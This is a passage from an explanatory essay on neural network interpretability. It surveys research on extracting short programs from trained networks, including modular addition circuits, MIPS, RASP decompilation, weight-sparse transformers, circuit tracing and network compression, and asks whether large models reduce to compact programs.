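1. It looks up the sine and cosine of *wa* and *wb*, where *a* and *b* are the two numbers.
2. It combines them with a school identity, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), and the matching one for the sine.
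3. For every possible answer *c*, it computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*).
4. It adds up the results from five dials, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine is 1, its maximum, when *c* is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. One slow dial would barely separate neighbouring answers, but if the five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer one too high scores about −2.

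Nanda and colleagues confirmed this in several ways. The lookup weights consisted almost entirely of waves at a handful of frequencies. A single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network. The formula in step 3, summed over the five dials, explained 95 per cent of the variation in the final scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from those scores sharply raised the network's loss. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had only been adding noise.

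They also found that the method had formed gradually, well before the jump in test results. Training steadily pushed the weights to be smaller, which favoured the dials over the memorised answers and eventually erased those answers. Without that push or something similar, the network never got past memorising.

In this case, training found a program that fits on a page, though programmers already had a shorter one, `(a + b) % 113`. Training can also find other programs for the same sum. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms.

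According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that learn multiplication on the same kind of dial turn it into addition. With 7 in place of 113, for instance, 2 can be written as 3² and 4 as 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, or 729, which leaves a remainder of 1, the same as 2 × 4 = 8. Researchers had thought the algorithm was less readable than the one for addition because the weights appeared to use every frequency at once. The paper attributes this to their using the wrong mathematical tool, and finds that the weights are sparse again when analysed with the right one.

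### Python from small networks

Reading the addition network took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the job for recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers forward as memory. Their system, MIPS, trains the smallest network that can do a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and checks whether the memory takes only discrete values. If it does, MIPS represents those values as bits or whole numbers and searches for the simplest formulas that connect them.

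When a network learned to add binary numbers, its memory states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which in this case were the output digit and the carry. The Python program extracted from the network sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of the three digits being added (the two input digits and the old carry) are 1. This is the method children learn at school, applied to binary. The researchers then used a verification program to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly, which testing could not have shown for the network.

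MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model given only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any tasks that the networks failed to learn, so the 62 don't include them.

Most failures had one of two causes. In some networks the memory was slightly noisy, so a few entries in the extracted table were wrong and no simple formula fitted the table. Other networks, trained to report which number had appeared most often, stored information as continuous values, but MIPS was designed for discrete ones.

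None of the 30 failures shows that the task had no short program. Michaud and colleagues had described each task in a phrase or a formula, and a programmer could write one of the tasks MIPS failed on, "the largest number seen so far", in one line.

### Programs compiled into weights, and back

People can also work in reverse, turning a program into weights. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do, such as selecting earlier tokens and averaging over them. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a transformer that is standard except that it leaves out a routine step for rescaling the numbers between layers. One example program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network gives equal attention to every token so far, counts each "x" as 1 and anything else as 0, and takes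 the average.

Every weight in such a network follows from a person's instructions, with no training, which proves that training isn't the only way to produce weights. But somebody has to write the program first, and the known examples are small. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 121 programs written by GPT-4 and another of 86.

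In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from ordinary trained transformers. They rewrote each network as an equivalent program, with separate lines for the many routes that information can take through the layers, then deleted whatever made little difference to the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the deletions cut the program from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those lines calculate each character's share of the string and output the character with the largest share.

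They trained the networks on strings of fewer than 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. Some networks still worked on the longer strings, which suggests that they had learned a general method. The researchers obtained a short program for 17 of the 22 tasks where this happened, and for none of the other six. They counted a program as successful if it matched the network's output on at least 90 per cent of inputs, a much lower standard than for MIPS. A "line" can contain a whole table of learned numbers, so three lines may hold far more than 960 bits.

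### Language models in pieces

No one has done the same for a whole language model. Huang and colleagues think one probably couldn't be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied, but they expect it may contain small programs for particular jobs. Researchers have already found one such program, called an induction head, in real language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next.

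Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made such pieces easier to find by training small models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of a model that could handle each of 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

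The part that handles quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type. The model still performed the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze every other node at its average value. When they removed only the few nodes involved in a task, performance collapsed.

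Another part determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting an unknown fault supports the explanation much more strongly than fitting known behaviour would.

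These explanations cover 20 two-way choices and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unexplained. On average, the parts were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues could not keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

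In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model that people use. They trained a substitute for the parts of the model that process each token separately. The substitute consists of "features", artificial neurons that are rarely active and often respond to something recognisable, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular prompt.

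The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The trace shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does work out the state before answering, although the trace also shows a parallel shortcut.

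These methods explain much less of a model's behaviour than such examples suggest. The largest substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. Lindsey and colleagues found the traces satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those traces reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each trace covers one prompt, and often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after the researchers remove the less important parts. The original method also didn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to explain this.

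The substitute is probably much longer than the model it describes. The one for the 18-layer model had up to 10 million features. If that model works on lists of 1,000 numbers, it has about 200 million weights, but the features need 10 billion weights for their inputs alone. The features may be easier to understand than the original neurons, but they don't provide the short program needed for this test.

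### How far a network shrinks

It is much easier to make a network smaller than to make it readable. One way is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Another is pruning, which removes weights that matter little. In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh removed half the weights from language models with about 175 billion parameters, without retraining them and with little loss of accuracy. If the remaining weights take four bits each, and one more bit per original weight records which ones are left, the average is three bits per original weight instead of 16:

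0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 bits

That is a fivefold reduction. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T (2025) goes further, with 2 billion weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, but its developers had to train it that way from the start. These savings agree fairly well with the estimates that a network stores only a few bits per parameter. They remove redundancy in how the network is stored, but a fivefold reduction would still leave Mistral Large 4 with about 3 × 10^12 bits, some 500 times as many as in the human genome.

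Two much smaller networks did surprisingly well in 2025 on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model repeatedly applies a two-layer network to its own draft answer. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao (who also worked on MIPS) and Albert Gu, has no prior training. It starts afresh on each puzzle and searches for the shortest description of the grids it can find, which is meant to produce the missing grid as well.

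| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, a language model | 671 billion | 16% | 1% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |

The comparison makes the small networks look better than they are. They were tested on published puzzles, while DeepSeek R1 was tested on hidden ones. The Tiny Recursive Model scored a few points lower when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on hidden puzzles. It also trained on the example pairs of the puzzles it would face, along with about 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. Every copy has its own learned list of 512 numbers, which the 7 million figure excludes. For roughly 900 puzzles, those lists would hold about 460 million numbers.

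CompressARC has no such hidden store, but Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge about the puzzles into its structure, for example that colours are interchangeable and that directions matter. Both networks can only do grid puzzles, and large language models have since scored far higher on those. Still, the results show that inferring a rule from a few examples doesn't always take billions of weights.

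### Short programs or irreducible detail

*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an online essay, argues that we should expect to find short programs inside large networks. It hypothesises that training works because it effectively searches for simple programs built from reusable parts. Besides the addition network, it cites a network for classifying photographs in which a detector for dogs' heads draws on detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help to recognise both wheels and faces. The essay leaves open how small adjustments to weights could find short programs when searching for them directly is impractically slow.

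Alternatively, much of what a network learns may be detail about the world that can't be described more briefly. Some of it certainly is, such as people's birth dates. It is harder to tell whether skills are like that too, as von Neumann suspected of vision. For example, knowing which remark would hurt a friend may depend on a few principles, or on thousands of particular cases that no principle sums up.

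Both views could be right about different parts of the same model, since its methods for reasoning could be compact and its store of facts large. If a small model with access to a library could match a large one in reasoning and conversation, that would suggest that most of the large model's extra weights hold facts and that the skills themselves are compact. It would also be evidence of compact skills if researchers could explain more and more of a model's behaviour without making the explanation much longer.

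If the explanation has to grow in step with the behaviour it covers, the network is more likely to contain irreducible detail. The results so far slightly favour this, since the substitutes in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments matched the original more often as the number of features rose. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues also found in 2024 that the more text a model had trained on, the more its performance fell when they reduced the precision of its weights afterwards. This could be because training gradually fills the weights with detail, or just because the weights encode it less robustly.

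Finding a short program that works proves that one exists for that task, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, since modular multiplication also looked irregular until someone analysed it the right way. Researchers have found short programs for arithmetic, sorting and matching brackets. For most of what language models do, they have found neither a short program nor a good reason to think there is none.

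Even a complete and readable program might be too long for anyone to read. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Spending one minute on each would take 250 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, an eighth of the labour that went into Cyc. This estimate doesn't include the time needed to study how the features are connected.
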